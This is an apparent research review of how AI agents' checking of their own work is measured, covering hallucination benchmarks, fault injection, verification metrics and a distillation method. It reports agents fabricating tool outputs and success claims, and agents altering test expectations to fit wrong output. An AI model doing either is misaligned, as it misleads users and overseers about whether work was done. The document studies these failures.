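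Accuracy also fell as runs got longer. Across three models, it averaged 29.9% on runs of up to five steps and 11.4% on runs of 11 or more. Some of that decline is expected because a longer run has more steps to choose from. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

*AgentHallu* has a more basic limitation as evidence about self-verification. The models were told to look for a hallucination in finished runs, mostly by other models. The results therefore measure how well they work as judges, not how well an agent catches its own hallucinations in the middle of a task.

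In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled every error they found in a run, not just the one responsible for the outcome. Their 148 runs contain 841 errors, and one category covers agents that invent tool outputs or claim abilities they lack. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of research questions, and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Each run took 30 to 40 minutes to label and cost $12.66, so labelling all of them once took roughly 75 to 100 hours. The researchers added constraints to the SWE-bench prompts to provoke more errors, so the errors weren't entirely natural.

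Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best model at the time, scored only 18.3% on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench for identifying both the location and type of an error. Much of the difficulty came from reading a whole run at once. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% on GAIA in a single reading and 61.6% when their system judged each step separately. Their measure is the share of reported errors that match a human label, so it doesn't penalize missed errors.

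Madvil and colleagues also found faults in the labels. In one run, the agent kept making the same malformed call to scroll down a page. The annotators sometimes placed the error at the step where the model wrote the call and sometimes at the step where the tool rejected it. An evaluator who uses natural errors can avoid some of these faults by choosing errors that the tool log or environment state can confirm.

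### Moments frozen from real runs

Natural errors have another drawback, which is that two models rarely make the same one. A frozen moment puts every model in the same situation. Zhang and colleagues built *MIRAGE-Bench* in five steps:

1. They ran agents in six existing environments, including simulated websites, a simulated company and code repositories. They chose or edited tasks that were likely to produce a risky situation, such as an impossible request or an action that fails to have its expected effect.
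2. They discarded failures with other causes, such as unfamiliarity with a website, and kept steps where the context held enough evidence for a correct decision.
3. At each of these steps, they saved everything the model would see: the instructions, the history and the latest observation.
4. They used the model o4-mini to create more snapshots by changing a detail, such as the question that a colleague asks the agent.
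5. They gave the snapshots to the models under test, which wrote only the next action.

In one snapshot, the agent has to tell several colleagues about their invalid passwords. It has messaged Mike Chen and tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and the screen still shows Mike's chat. The correct next action is to open Mark's chat. In the original run, the agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

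An LLM judge, again o4-mini, labels each action as faithful (2 points), incomplete (1) or hallucinated (0). An action is incomplete if, for example, the agent keeps searching for a button that doesn't exist without inventing it or reporting that the task is impossible. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that score 0.

Among models that completed the evaluation, the hallucination rate ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. These models are old, so we can infer little about current agents from their rates. The differences between situations are more informative. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59.3% of snapshots with an unachievable goal and in none with a distracting pop-up, so an evaluator could change its average substantially by changing the mix of situations. The judge agreed with human labels on 75.6% of a sample of 160, which is too low to draw conclusions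 from small differences between models.

Most of the snapshots test whether a model will invent something, so a model can pass without catching any error. The snapshots where an earlier action has already gone wrong, as with the password message, come closest to testing self-verification, but even their history usually comes from a different model. The test also stops after one action. A model that continues to explore gets one point, although its next step might have been the check that revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future tests let the run continue.

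Pakhomov and colleagues did this by saving the environment along with the history. They chose 319 moments, each two thirds of the way through a grid task, when an agent had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over for up to 24 steps. To check that restoring a moment worked, the researchers first made five copies of each of 200 other moments and ran them with a fixed script. Every copy ended in the same state as the original.

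At each of the 319 moments, they compared four versions of the history while leaving the grid unchanged.

| History | Share of target entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Altered so that the agent appears to have entered the right value | 44% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a note that names the error and the right value | 66% |

The altered history contained the right value, yet agents did worse with it than with the original. They may have failed to return to the entry because it looked finished, although Pakhomov and colleagues leave other explanations open. If so, a harness that removes an error from its summary makes the error harder to catch, as with the kettle summary that read "refund issued". The 66% figure also shows how much a hint can help.

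These percentages are not detection rates, because an agent could also gain points by filling in other squares correctly. The score covered the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries, which included the known error at 272 of the 319 moments. Also, 71% of the continuations used all 24 steps, so some agents may have run out of steps.

A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The researchers changed the receipt and the database independently. When an action had not taken effect, agents completed 45% of tasks if the receipt correctly reported failure and 28% if it falsely reported success. When the action had taken effect, they completed 49% if the receipt correctly reported success and 38% if it falsely reported failure. Agents evidently relied on the receipts and often did not recover from false ones.

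### Mistakes planted in a dialogue

Planting a mistake in a written dialogue takes much less work than finding one. The evaluator also knows exactly what is wrong and where, so annotators don't have to trace errors backwards. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) uses this control to separate errors made by the model, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, from errors caused by the environment. Researchers can also plant defects in files for an agent to review.

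In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) introduced ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 dialogues with planted errors, some from the user and others from the assistant. The dialogues cover 10 domains and 88 tools. The researchers gave 12 models two kinds of task. In the critique task, a model diagnosed errors in someone else's dialogue. In the self-reflection task, it had to detect and repair its own earlier tool-use mistakes.

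The models reliably identified users' errors but struggled with the assistant's. Their performance also dropped sharply from critique to self-reflection. This is a good reason to doubt that a model's skill at judging other agents, which *AgentHallu* measures, carries over to its own work. But the self-reflection task also required the models to repair the error, so the drop doesn't measure only their failure to notice their own errors.

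A planted assistant error also differs from a real one because it puts text in the assistant's turn that the model might never have written. The error could be easier to notice because it looks out of character, or harder because the model never went through the reasoning that would have led to it. An evaluator can't tell which effect is larger without also collecting the model's real mistakes.

The evaluator also decides which mistakes to plant and how often, so a high score on evenly balanced error types may not reliably predict how well an agent catches its own errors if most of them are of one type. Finally, a fixed dialogue tests rereading better than it tests looking things up. In the kettle case, it could show whether a model notices that no second refund call exists, but not whether an agent would decide to use the status tool.

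### Faults injected into live tools

In fault injection, the agent works in a live environment while the evaluator alters a tool call, a tool result or the environment itself and checks whether the agent notices. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used this method to compare explicit errors with silent faults, which are wrong results in the expected format with no error message.

Silent faults are common outside experiments. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research services and found that 11 returned a well-formed but wrong result for at least one request containing a plausible mistake. Some, for example, ignored a misnamed filter and returned unfiltered data. A service that changes after an agent is deployed can cause similar faults.

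Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, whose simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel services keep track of changes. The median task had five user requests. Six models attempted the tasks, in three pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

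Each task ran under five conditions. In one, the tools worked normally. In the others, a single fault occurred once during the run:

- **Timeout:** The call returned a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** The tool disappeared, and a message reported it as unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter:** The tool rejected the call because of an unknown argument.
- **Wrong value:** The call succeeded, but the result was false. A number might be 20% to 60% too high or too low, or a list might lack an item. The environment itself remained correct.

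Two runs per condition made 240 trials for each model. Kraishan also repeated the experiment on the two Claude models with an extra instruction, which added 480 trials and brought the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool, and analysed the remaining 1,694.

An LLM judge decided whether the agent had noticed a fault by reading the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. The judge was not told whether the trial contained a fault. It agreed with a human on 85.9% of 92 trials, with a kappa of 0.69, which is reasonable, but some of its judgments may be wrong.

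| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three explicit faults. The rate was almost the same for each fault, even though an agent can retry after a timeout but needs a new plan after losing a tool. The rate was 32.5 points lower when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at about the same point in the runs, so timing is unlikely to explain the difference in their rates.

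Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials in which the tool silently returned a wrong value, but also in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. Some of the reports after a wrong value would presumably have occurred anyway, so Kraishan can attribute only the difference of 32.0 points to the fault.

A simple model turns this into an estimate of detection. Let *b* be the chance that an agent reports a problem regardless of the fault, and *d* the chance that it detects the fault. If the two are independent, the share of trials with a report is

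r = b + (1 − b)d

and therefore

d = (r − b) / (1 − b)

For wrong values, d = (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. By this estimate, agents missed more than half of the wrong values, which are silent faults. The result is quite sensitive to the 26.8% baseline, which has a 95% confidence interval of 17.8% to 36.5%. Detection of wrong values would be 50% at the lower limit and 35% at the upper limit.

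The baseline is an imperfect measure of false alarms. Kraishan left out fault-free trials in which the chosen call returned a real error, such as a login failure, because agents were right to mention those. But a successful call can also return bad news, and the judge may have counted an agent's reasonable comment on it as a reported problem. The fault-free trials also used a call from the middle of the run, while many faults occurred earlier. Comparing the same call with and without the fault, as Gurram did in paired runs for wrong arguments, would give a closer match.

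Over 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups showed no clear difference in how often they reached the right final state. The gap in noticing the problem was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and was not statistically significant for DeepSeek.

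This result needs some caution because the judge relied on what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. Reasoning models may notice more of the faults in their private reasoning, which would fit with their more frequent changes of plan. Three pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. In addition, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

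Telling the agents to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they had expected did not help. Noticing rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary Claude model and 2.5 for the reasoning version, and neither change was statistically significant. For wrong values, the rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan contrasts this with *Tools Fail* (2024), by Sun, Min and colleagues, in which a short warning helped models detect silent errors. Those models were judging a single result on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had a task to finish. That may explain the difference, but testing one instruction on two related models isn't enough to establish that.

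The final states are harder to interpret. Kraishan compared each one with the state the same model reached in a fault-free run, but even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only the missing tool clearly did harm. Wrong values seem harmless by this measure because agents often reported a value without changing anything. A user who asked for an account balance could get the wrong figure while the account remained correct.

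An agent can also notice a fault and still respond badly. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, agents that were warned about a suspect result still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. The rate fell to 18.2% when the prompt allowed them to answer "cannot be determined". An evaluator who counted only wrong answers would have attributed many of them to poor detection, even though the agents had already been warned.

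### Trusting a tool and noticing an invention

Fault injection tests whether an agent trusts its tools too much, not whether it notices its own hallucinations. Suppose the payment service falsely returns "refund complete, code R-7719". The code is now in the trajectory as a genuine tool result, so an agent that passes it on hasn't made anything up. To catch the error, the agent would have to find a conflict with something else it knows or look up the refund separately.

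Searching the tool log would expose the invented code in the original kettle run, but the false code from the payment service would pass the same check. An agent could therefore do well on one kind of error and badly on the other.

Some studies use "fabrication" both for results an agent makes up and for faulty tool data it repeats. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools ended in confident fabrication, usually because the agent accepted faulty data when it first arrived. Repeating such data can seriously mislead a user, but the agent's error is failing to question a source, so the rate doesn't show how often agents make up results themselves.

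To test whether agents catch their own hallucinations, an evaluator has to let the agents produce them. Agents are more likely to hallucinate when information is missing, the goal can't be reached, or a tool has been disabled, as in OpenAI's tests. The evaluator can then use the tool log to find runs in which the agent cited a result that no tool returned. This is slower than planting errors, because many runs will contain no hallucinations and a careful model may produce very few.

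It also makes models harder to compare. If each model faces its own inventions, one may get a set that is easier to catch, but giving them all the same set means that most are checking inventions from another model. No design avoids this completely, but evaluators can still compare different checks fairly on a single model. They can save the history and environment just after an invention, as Pakhomov and colleagues did after a wrong entry, and continue from the same point several times with each check.

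If the evaluator collects only inventions that survived into the final report, the sample omits every invention the agent caught along the way, and the agent's checking looks worse than it is. The evaluator can avoid this bias by selecting each invention as soon as it appears in the trajectory, before the agent has had a chance to correct it.

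## Scoring the check separately from the final result

Selecting an error before the agent has had a chance to correct it also lets an evaluator score the check separately. Final accuracy, the share of tasks that end in a correct state, doesn't show how much the checks contributed. Suppose two agents each finish with 60% of their tasks correct. The first agent's first complete solutions were right on 58% of tasks, and its checks found almost nothing. The second agent's were right on 30%, and its checks exposed errors that it then repaired.

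A task can also pass while the error is still there. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved 129 moments just after an agent had made a mistake and had various models continue from each one. In the AppWorld benchmark, 84 of these continuations passed the test of task success, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Conversely, in customer-service tasks with a known fix, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 18 errors when given repair guidance, but never met all the other requirements, which included finishing the task and telling the user about the error.

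An evaluator needs to know whether the work was right when the agent began checking it, what the check showed, and whether the work was right at the end. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recorded all three for ten agents.

### From a run to three labels

The tasks were the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent carries out at a command line. Each has official tests that grade the resulting files and services. Luo and colleagues ran ten models three times on every task in a harness called Terminus-2. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2* documentation, the harness gives the model a single tool, an interactive terminal, and never prompts a person for input.

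One task was to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The file had two gaps, and the agent had to fill them and compile the result. Luo and colleagues analysed this run, like the others, in five steps:

1. They found the candidate solution, the first complete solution in the run that the agent could have submitted for grading. Here it was the first saved proof with no gaps.
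2. They started a fresh environment and replayed the agent's recorded commands up to and including the one that completed the candidate.
3. They ran the official tests on the rebuilt state. The proof failed.
4. They classified the agent's first round of checks as "error", "no error" or "unresolved". The agent had run the compiler, which rejected a line of the proof, so the label was "error". A check that crashed or timed out without a usable result would have been "unresolved".
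5. They graded the final state with the same tests. The agent had rewritten the faulty line and compiled the proof again, and it passed.

Three LLM judges did the first and fourth steps by reading the trajectory, without seeing the official grade. At least two had to agree exactly. In the 4% of runs where no two did, the judge that had done best in an earlier trial decided. The judges identified the exact tool call that completed the candidate, since an agent may write a file and test it within the same step. If a single call both completed the candidate and tested it, the replay included the check.

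Candidates appeared in 2,562 of the 2,669 available runs, and 2,498 of the 2,549 attempted replays (98.0%) produced a valid grade. A replay can finish and still differ from the original, for example if a command downloads a newer version of a package. Luo and colleagues excluded failed replays, but they don't describe comparing the replayed output with the original. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses a stricter procedure that masks harmless differences such as timestamps, compares every output, and drops the run at the first mismatch.

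### The metrics and the average results

Let *c* be 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if it is wrong, define *f* the same way for the final state, and let *z* be the outcome of the first round of checks. The averages below weight the ten models equally.

| Metric | Formula | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Check rate | P(agent checks, given a candidate) | 99.53% |
| Usable outcome rate | P(z is not unresolved, given a check) | 99.36% |
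| Error detection rate | P(z = error, given c = 0) | 61.43% |
| Error-signal precision | P(c = 0, given z = error) | 92.65% |
| Correct pass rate | P(z = no error, given c = 1) | 90.25% |
| Pass reliability | P(c = 1, given z = no error) | 51.52% |
| Repair rate | P(f = 1, given c = 0 and z = error) | 49.36% |

The false alarm rate is P(z = error, given c = 1). It is at most 9.75% on average, because 90.25% of correct candidates passed and the rest include a few unresolved checks. Luo and colleagues abbreviate the correct pass rate as CPR in their definitions and CAR in their results for each model. Similarly, they abbreviate pass reliability as VPR and then VPC. The averages match, so these are the same metrics.

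Agents almost always checked a finished solution but checked individual edits far less often. When a check exposed an error, the solution was nearly always wrong. But the checks exposed no error in almost four in ten wrong solutions, and a solution that passed was about as likely to be wrong as right. Agents repaired only about half of the errors their checks exposed.

Despite these results, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first candidate (31.93%) and the final state (57.34%), so more than two fifths of the final score came from work done after the agent had something it could have submitted. The gain ranged from 14.6 to 36.5 points. It is slightly approximate because the initial figure is a share of the replayed candidates, while the final figure is a share of all runs.

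Seven of the ten models show how much the metrics vary:

| Model | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Error detection | Error-signal precision | Pass reliability | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.02% | 26.60% | 69.75% | 98.69% | 29.75% | 23.65% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.27% | 46.44% | 66.00% | 95.64% | 42.15% | 32.70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.01% | 56.93% | 63.44% | 92.91% | 54.07% | 54.95% |
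| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.61% | 77.15% | 48.92% | 89.31% | 55.84% | 67.90% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.79% | 78.65% | 53.83% | 91.63% | 62.77% | 75.68% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49.24% | 77.53% | 57.79% | 85.48% | 67.32% | 71.21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.24% | 78.65% | 49.60% | 86.93% | 64.21% | 75.46% |

Across the ten models, the repair rate is almost perfectly correlated with final accuracy (r = 0.98). Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how important recovery is, and they may be right. But every successful repair also counts towards final accuracy, and a model that is better at the tasks should also be better at repairs, so the correlation can't show how much an agent would gain from learning to repair its errors.

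### Why stronger agents detected fewer of their errors

GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.60% of its wrong candidates, while the far weaker Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed 69.75%. More broadly, the four models with the highest final accuracy had the four lowest detection rates. Luo and colleagues did not test why, so the explanations that follow are conjectures.

Stronger models may make errors that are harder to expose. Qwen3.5-9B got 88% of its candidates wrong, and many of those may have failed as soon as it ran them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models' answers more often contained surface errors such as contradictions, while stronger models tended to follow an early mistake with a consistent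 argument for the wrong answer. The study used older models to judge text, whereas an agent can run its program.

GPT-5.5 may also have removed the easy errors before it had a complete candidate. If an agent compiles each part as it writes, the detection rate doesn't count the mistakes it fixes along the way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, suggest something similar for models that reason at length. They searched answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. The models that already checked their work while solving a problem gained very little from checking it again.

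Another possibility is that more of a strong model's remaining errors come from misreading the task. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that the wrong patches coding agents wrote in repeated attempts at the same task were nearly identical. An agent that misreads a task the same way each time would probably base its own tests on that misreading, so the wrong program would pass them.

Part of the gap probably comes from the measurement, which covers only the first round of checks. The published rates allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. For GPT-5.5, the share of all candidates that were wrong, exposed in the first round and then repaired was

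0.508 × 0.496 × 0.755 = 0.190

or 19.0%. But GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29.4 points. At least 10 points of that must have come from wrong candidates in which the first round exposed no error, and these make up about a fifth of all its wrong candidates. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-9B gives 14.5%, which accounts for nearly all of its 14.6-point gain. GPT-5.5 therefore probably found many errors in later rounds, although an unrelated edit may have fixed some of them. Qwen3.5-9B may have found more errors later too, but it repaired so few that they would barely affect its score.

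Giving every model the same errors, as Dokme and colleagues do, would make the comparison fairer, but most models would then be checking another model's work.

### The same check at different base rates

Pass reliability and error-signal precision depend on how often the agent is right before it checks, as well as on the check. Let *a* be initial accuracy, *d* the error detection rate and *s* the correct pass rate. If every check gives a usable outcome, then

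pass reliability = as / (as + (1 − a)(1 − d))

error-signal precision = (1 − a)d / ((1 − a)d + a(1 − s))

The table shows the results of the same check on two groups of 1,000 candidates, one with the study's average initial accuracy and one in which 90% are correct. For both groups, the check has the study's average rates, so *d* is 61.43% and *s* is 90.25%.

| | 31.93% correct at first | 90% correct at first |
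|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed | 288 | 812 |
| Correct, but the check reports an error | 31 | 88 |
| Wrong and detected | 418 | 61 |
| Wrong and missed | 263 | 39 |
| Pass reliability | 52% | 95% |
| Error-signal precision | 93% | 41% |

The check is equally good in both columns. In the first, a pass is weak evidence that the work is right, and a reported error is almost certainly real. In the second, most reported errors are false alarms, and a pass is usually right, mostly because the work was usually right to begin with. An evaluator who saw only the 95% might conclude that the agent was excellent at checking, even though it missed 39 of its 100 errors.

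Each outcome should shift the odds by the same factor in both columns. A pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by s / (1 − d), or about 2.3. A reported error multiplies the odds that the candidate is wrong by d / (1 − s), or about 6.3. A reported error is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, even when most reported errors are false alarms.

Lu and colleagues subtract initial accuracy from pass reliability and call the result verifier gain. This removes some of the base-rate effect and changes how the agents compare. Opus-4.8 and Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same gain, at 18.1 and 17.7 points, although Opus-4.8's checks look far better when judged by pass reliability, which was 67.32% for Opus-4.8 and 29.75% for Qwen3.5-9B.

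High initial accuracy is plausible. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-6 Astra reached a final accuracy of 87.4% in September 2026, and agents presumably do better on routine work than on a benchmark of hard tasks. When errors are even rarer, false alarms can far outnumber correct warnings. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of the citations in a set of papers were fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's warnings would be correct.

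The example keeps the detection rate fixed to isolate the effect of the base rate. In practice the detection rate would probably change too, because the stronger agents in the study detected fewer of their errors in the first round.

### Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong

False alarms matter because an agent may act on them. Luo and colleagues split final accuracy as follows:

final accuracy = initial accuracy + wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong

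The second term is the share of runs that turned a wrong candidate into a correct final state, and the third is the share that did the reverse. An evaluator who reports only the net gain can't tell an agent that repairs 10 solutions and breaks none from one that repairs 20 and breaks 10.

In the 1,000-candidate example, an agent with 90% initial accuracy detects 61 errors and, at the average repair rate, fixes about 30 of them. It also flags 88 correct solutions as wrong. If it breaks more than about a third of those while trying to fix them, acting on the check lowers its accuracy. At 31.93% initial accuracy, the agent would repair about 206 solutions and wrongly flag only 31, so acting on the check would help even if it broke all 31. A harness that forces agents to act on every reported error could therefore help a weak agent and harm a strong one.

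Agents sometimes destroy correct work. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) identifies five runs on SWE-bench Verified in which a coding agent wrote the correct patch and later corrupted or overwrote it. All five earlier patches passed the official tests. The count includes only cases where the agent's edit exactly matched the reference solution, so it is a minimum and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

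### What counts as detecting an error

The 61.43% detection rate measures how often the first round of checks produced evidence of a problem, and the share of errors that agents noticed in that round may be lower. Luo and colleagues told the judges to apply the label "error" whenever a check visibly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent didn't notice at first. If a program prints the wrong total and the agent replies that everything looks fine, the run counts as a detected error. The repair rate can understate how many errors agents noticed, because it counts errors they tried and failed to fix the same way as errors they overlooked.

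*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this distinction matters. It covers 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs with seven models and three harnesses, including Terminus-2. Signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But before the point after which recovery no longer occurred, agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Two people reviewed and finalised every label, with good agreement. However, they placed the point of no recovery with hindsight, so some of the difference may come from how they defined it.

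Even an agent that knows about an error may not be able to fix it. Dokme and colleagues tested this by telling models that an earlier action was wrong, then also where the error was, and then how to repair it. On tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, telling models that there was an error and where it was changed almost nothing. Repair guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs where a fix was known to exist. They also proved that 15 of their 129 errors were impossible to fix. Luo and colleagues didn't establish which errors were fixable, so some of their failed repairs may have been impossible.

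Some runs may also have ended before the agent could finish a repair. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that timeouts caused more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 under the default time limits, and up to about 68% with some harnesses. A repair rate measured under tight time limits therefore partly reflects speed.

The label "no error" is loose in a different way, because listing a directory and seeing that the required file exists counts as a check, and as a pass if nothing else goes wrong. If the agent in the Coq task had only listed its faulty proof file, the run would have been recorded as a wrong candidate that passed. The 51.52% pass reliability mixes file listings with proper test suites, and a pass from a good test suite could be much more reliable. Counting file listings as checks also helps explain why the check rate is so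 close to 100%.

The harness may have raised the check rate too. Its main prompt has no instruction to check work, which Luo and colleagues reasonably cite as evidence that the models chose to check. But they told the judges not to count confirmation prompts as checks, which suggests that the harness prompts agents to confirm that they have finished. That prompt could lead to a check.

The judges are another source of error. Luo and colleagues compared them with human-corrected labels on only 20 trajectories, where the judges were right 86.67%, 83.33% and 76.67% of the time. Those figures cover whether a candidate existed, whether the agent checked it and what the check showed. They don't cover whether the judge found the exact moment the candidate was complete, and all three judges agreed on that moment in only 74.29% of runs. If a judge places it too early, unfinished work counts as a wrong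 candidate, which lowers initial accuracy and exaggerates the later gain. A larger human sample would have shown how often this happened.

Finally, the official tests can be wrong. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 after finding faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues, who led the audit, found that the most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. In one task, the tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, although the instructions didn't mention this. An agent whose check passed a valid solution that failed this test would have appeared to miss an error. Luo and colleagues used the repaired version, which fixes the known faults but may still contain others.

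The main finding that many wrong solutions survive the first round of checks still holds. But the exact percentages depend on the labelling rules, and small differences between models deserve little weight, particularly as each model faced only 89 different tasks.

### Training agents on their own candidates

Luo and colleagues used the diagnosis to design a training method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD). Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". In the usual version, the teacher completes the task, so the student learns to check the teacher's solutions. But once deployed, the student has to check its own solutions, which may contain quite different mistakes.

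In SCVD, the student works until it has a complete candidate. The teacher then takes over in the same environment, with an instruction to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again. Luo and colleagues kept only the runs that passed the official tests and deleted the instruction from them, so the student would learn to check without being told to. They trained the student only on the teacher's part of each run. They also kept runs in which the candidate was already correct, as examples of when to stop.

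The teacher was GLM-5.2, and the students were three Qwen3.5 models. Each student had about 7,500 training examples, and the two methods used the same tasks.

| Student | Accuracy before training | After full-run distillation | After SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |

SCVD raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 12.7 points on average, 7.1 more than full-run distillation. On SWE-bench Verified, which used a different harness, full-run distillation lowered accuracy by between 6.4 and 25.9 points. SCVD lowered it by 2.2 points for the smallest student and raised it by 2.2 and 4.3 points for the other two.

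Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four versions of the data to test whether it matters which model writes the candidates. It reached 33.33% when it had written the candidates itself and 29.21% when the teacher had written them. Candidates from the two larger Qwen models gave results in between. These results support the reasoning behind SCVD only tentatively, because each is an average of three runs, which in some cases varied by several points.

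Only part of the improvement came from better checking. The students had trained only on what the teacher did after its first candidate, yet the accuracy of their own first candidates also rose, by an average of 5.5 points. The net gain after the first candidate rose by an average of 7.2 points. Right-to-wrong changes stayed below 2% for all three students. Luo and colleagues don't report detection and repair rates for the trained models, so the larger net gain could come from finding more errors, repairing more of them, or both.

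### Wrong solutions and invented actions

All of these results concern wrong solutions, because the official tests, like other state checks, can't detect a false account of the work. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success, with false evidence, in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, which suggests that it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause. Luo and colleagues' scheme would count a run with fabricated success as a missed error or a failed repair, the same as a run in which the agent admitted it was stuck. Dokme and colleagues do score honesty in tasks with a simulated user, where a run with a false claim can't count as a complete recovery.

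The same method could measure whether agents catch actions they have invented. An evaluator would find the first statement that the tool log contradicts, then record whether the agent's next check exposed it and whether it still appeared in the final report. But many invented actions may first appear in the final report, after which the agent makes no more checks. To score checks on these, the harness would have to let the agent review the report before the user sees it.

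## Tests and runtime checks that agents write for themselves

In long coding work, a pass from a test the agent wrote itself barely changes the odds that the work is right. The terminal study also found passing checks unreliable, but it counted a directory listing as a check, so that result might have little bearing on proper tests.

### How a wrong program passes its own test

Suppose a shop gives customers 30 days to return unwanted goods and 180 days to return faulty ones. An agent writes a function that decides whether a refund is due, along with a test:

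```python
def refund_due(days, faulty):
    return days <= 30

def test_refund_due():
    assert refund_due(10, faulty=True)
    assert not refund_due(34, faulty=True)
```

The test passes even though the function is wrong. The shop still owes a refund for a faulty kettle on day 34, but the second assertion repeats the agent's misreading of the policy. With only the first assertion, the test would also pass, because day 10 falls within both limits. A correct assertion for day 34 would have failed, but the agent could still have changed it or dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work.

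In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) found all of these problems in finite-element analysis, a numerical method for calculating how structures bend and vibrate. Six models worked on 17 programming tasks in two harnesses that let them run and revise their code. Of 1,020 trials, 677 ended with a correct program, 249 with an incorrect one, and 94 without a submission. Three LLM judges labelled the weaknesses in the agents' checks in the 249 trials with incorrect programs, and a fourth model settled disagreements. A trial could have several labels.

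| Weakness | Share of 249 trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D solver only on a unit cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks are too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took general properties such as a symmetric matrix as proof that its solver was right |
| Test and program share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter the same way in both |
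| Agent changes the test or its interpretation to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changes the program after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted an untested revision that gave negative accumulated plastic strain |
| Test accepts large errors | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna set a tolerance so wide that an answer of zero would pass |

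The first figure is high partly because of the study's design. The judges knew that each program had failed and could see the correct one. If tests pass on a wrong program, they must have left out the failing case, tolerated the error or expected the wrong answer. Nobody labelled the 677 correct trials, so the agents in those trials may have tested just as narrowly but written better programs. The three judges chose identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases. The shared errors are more informative, because more tests based on the same misreading would not have exposed them.

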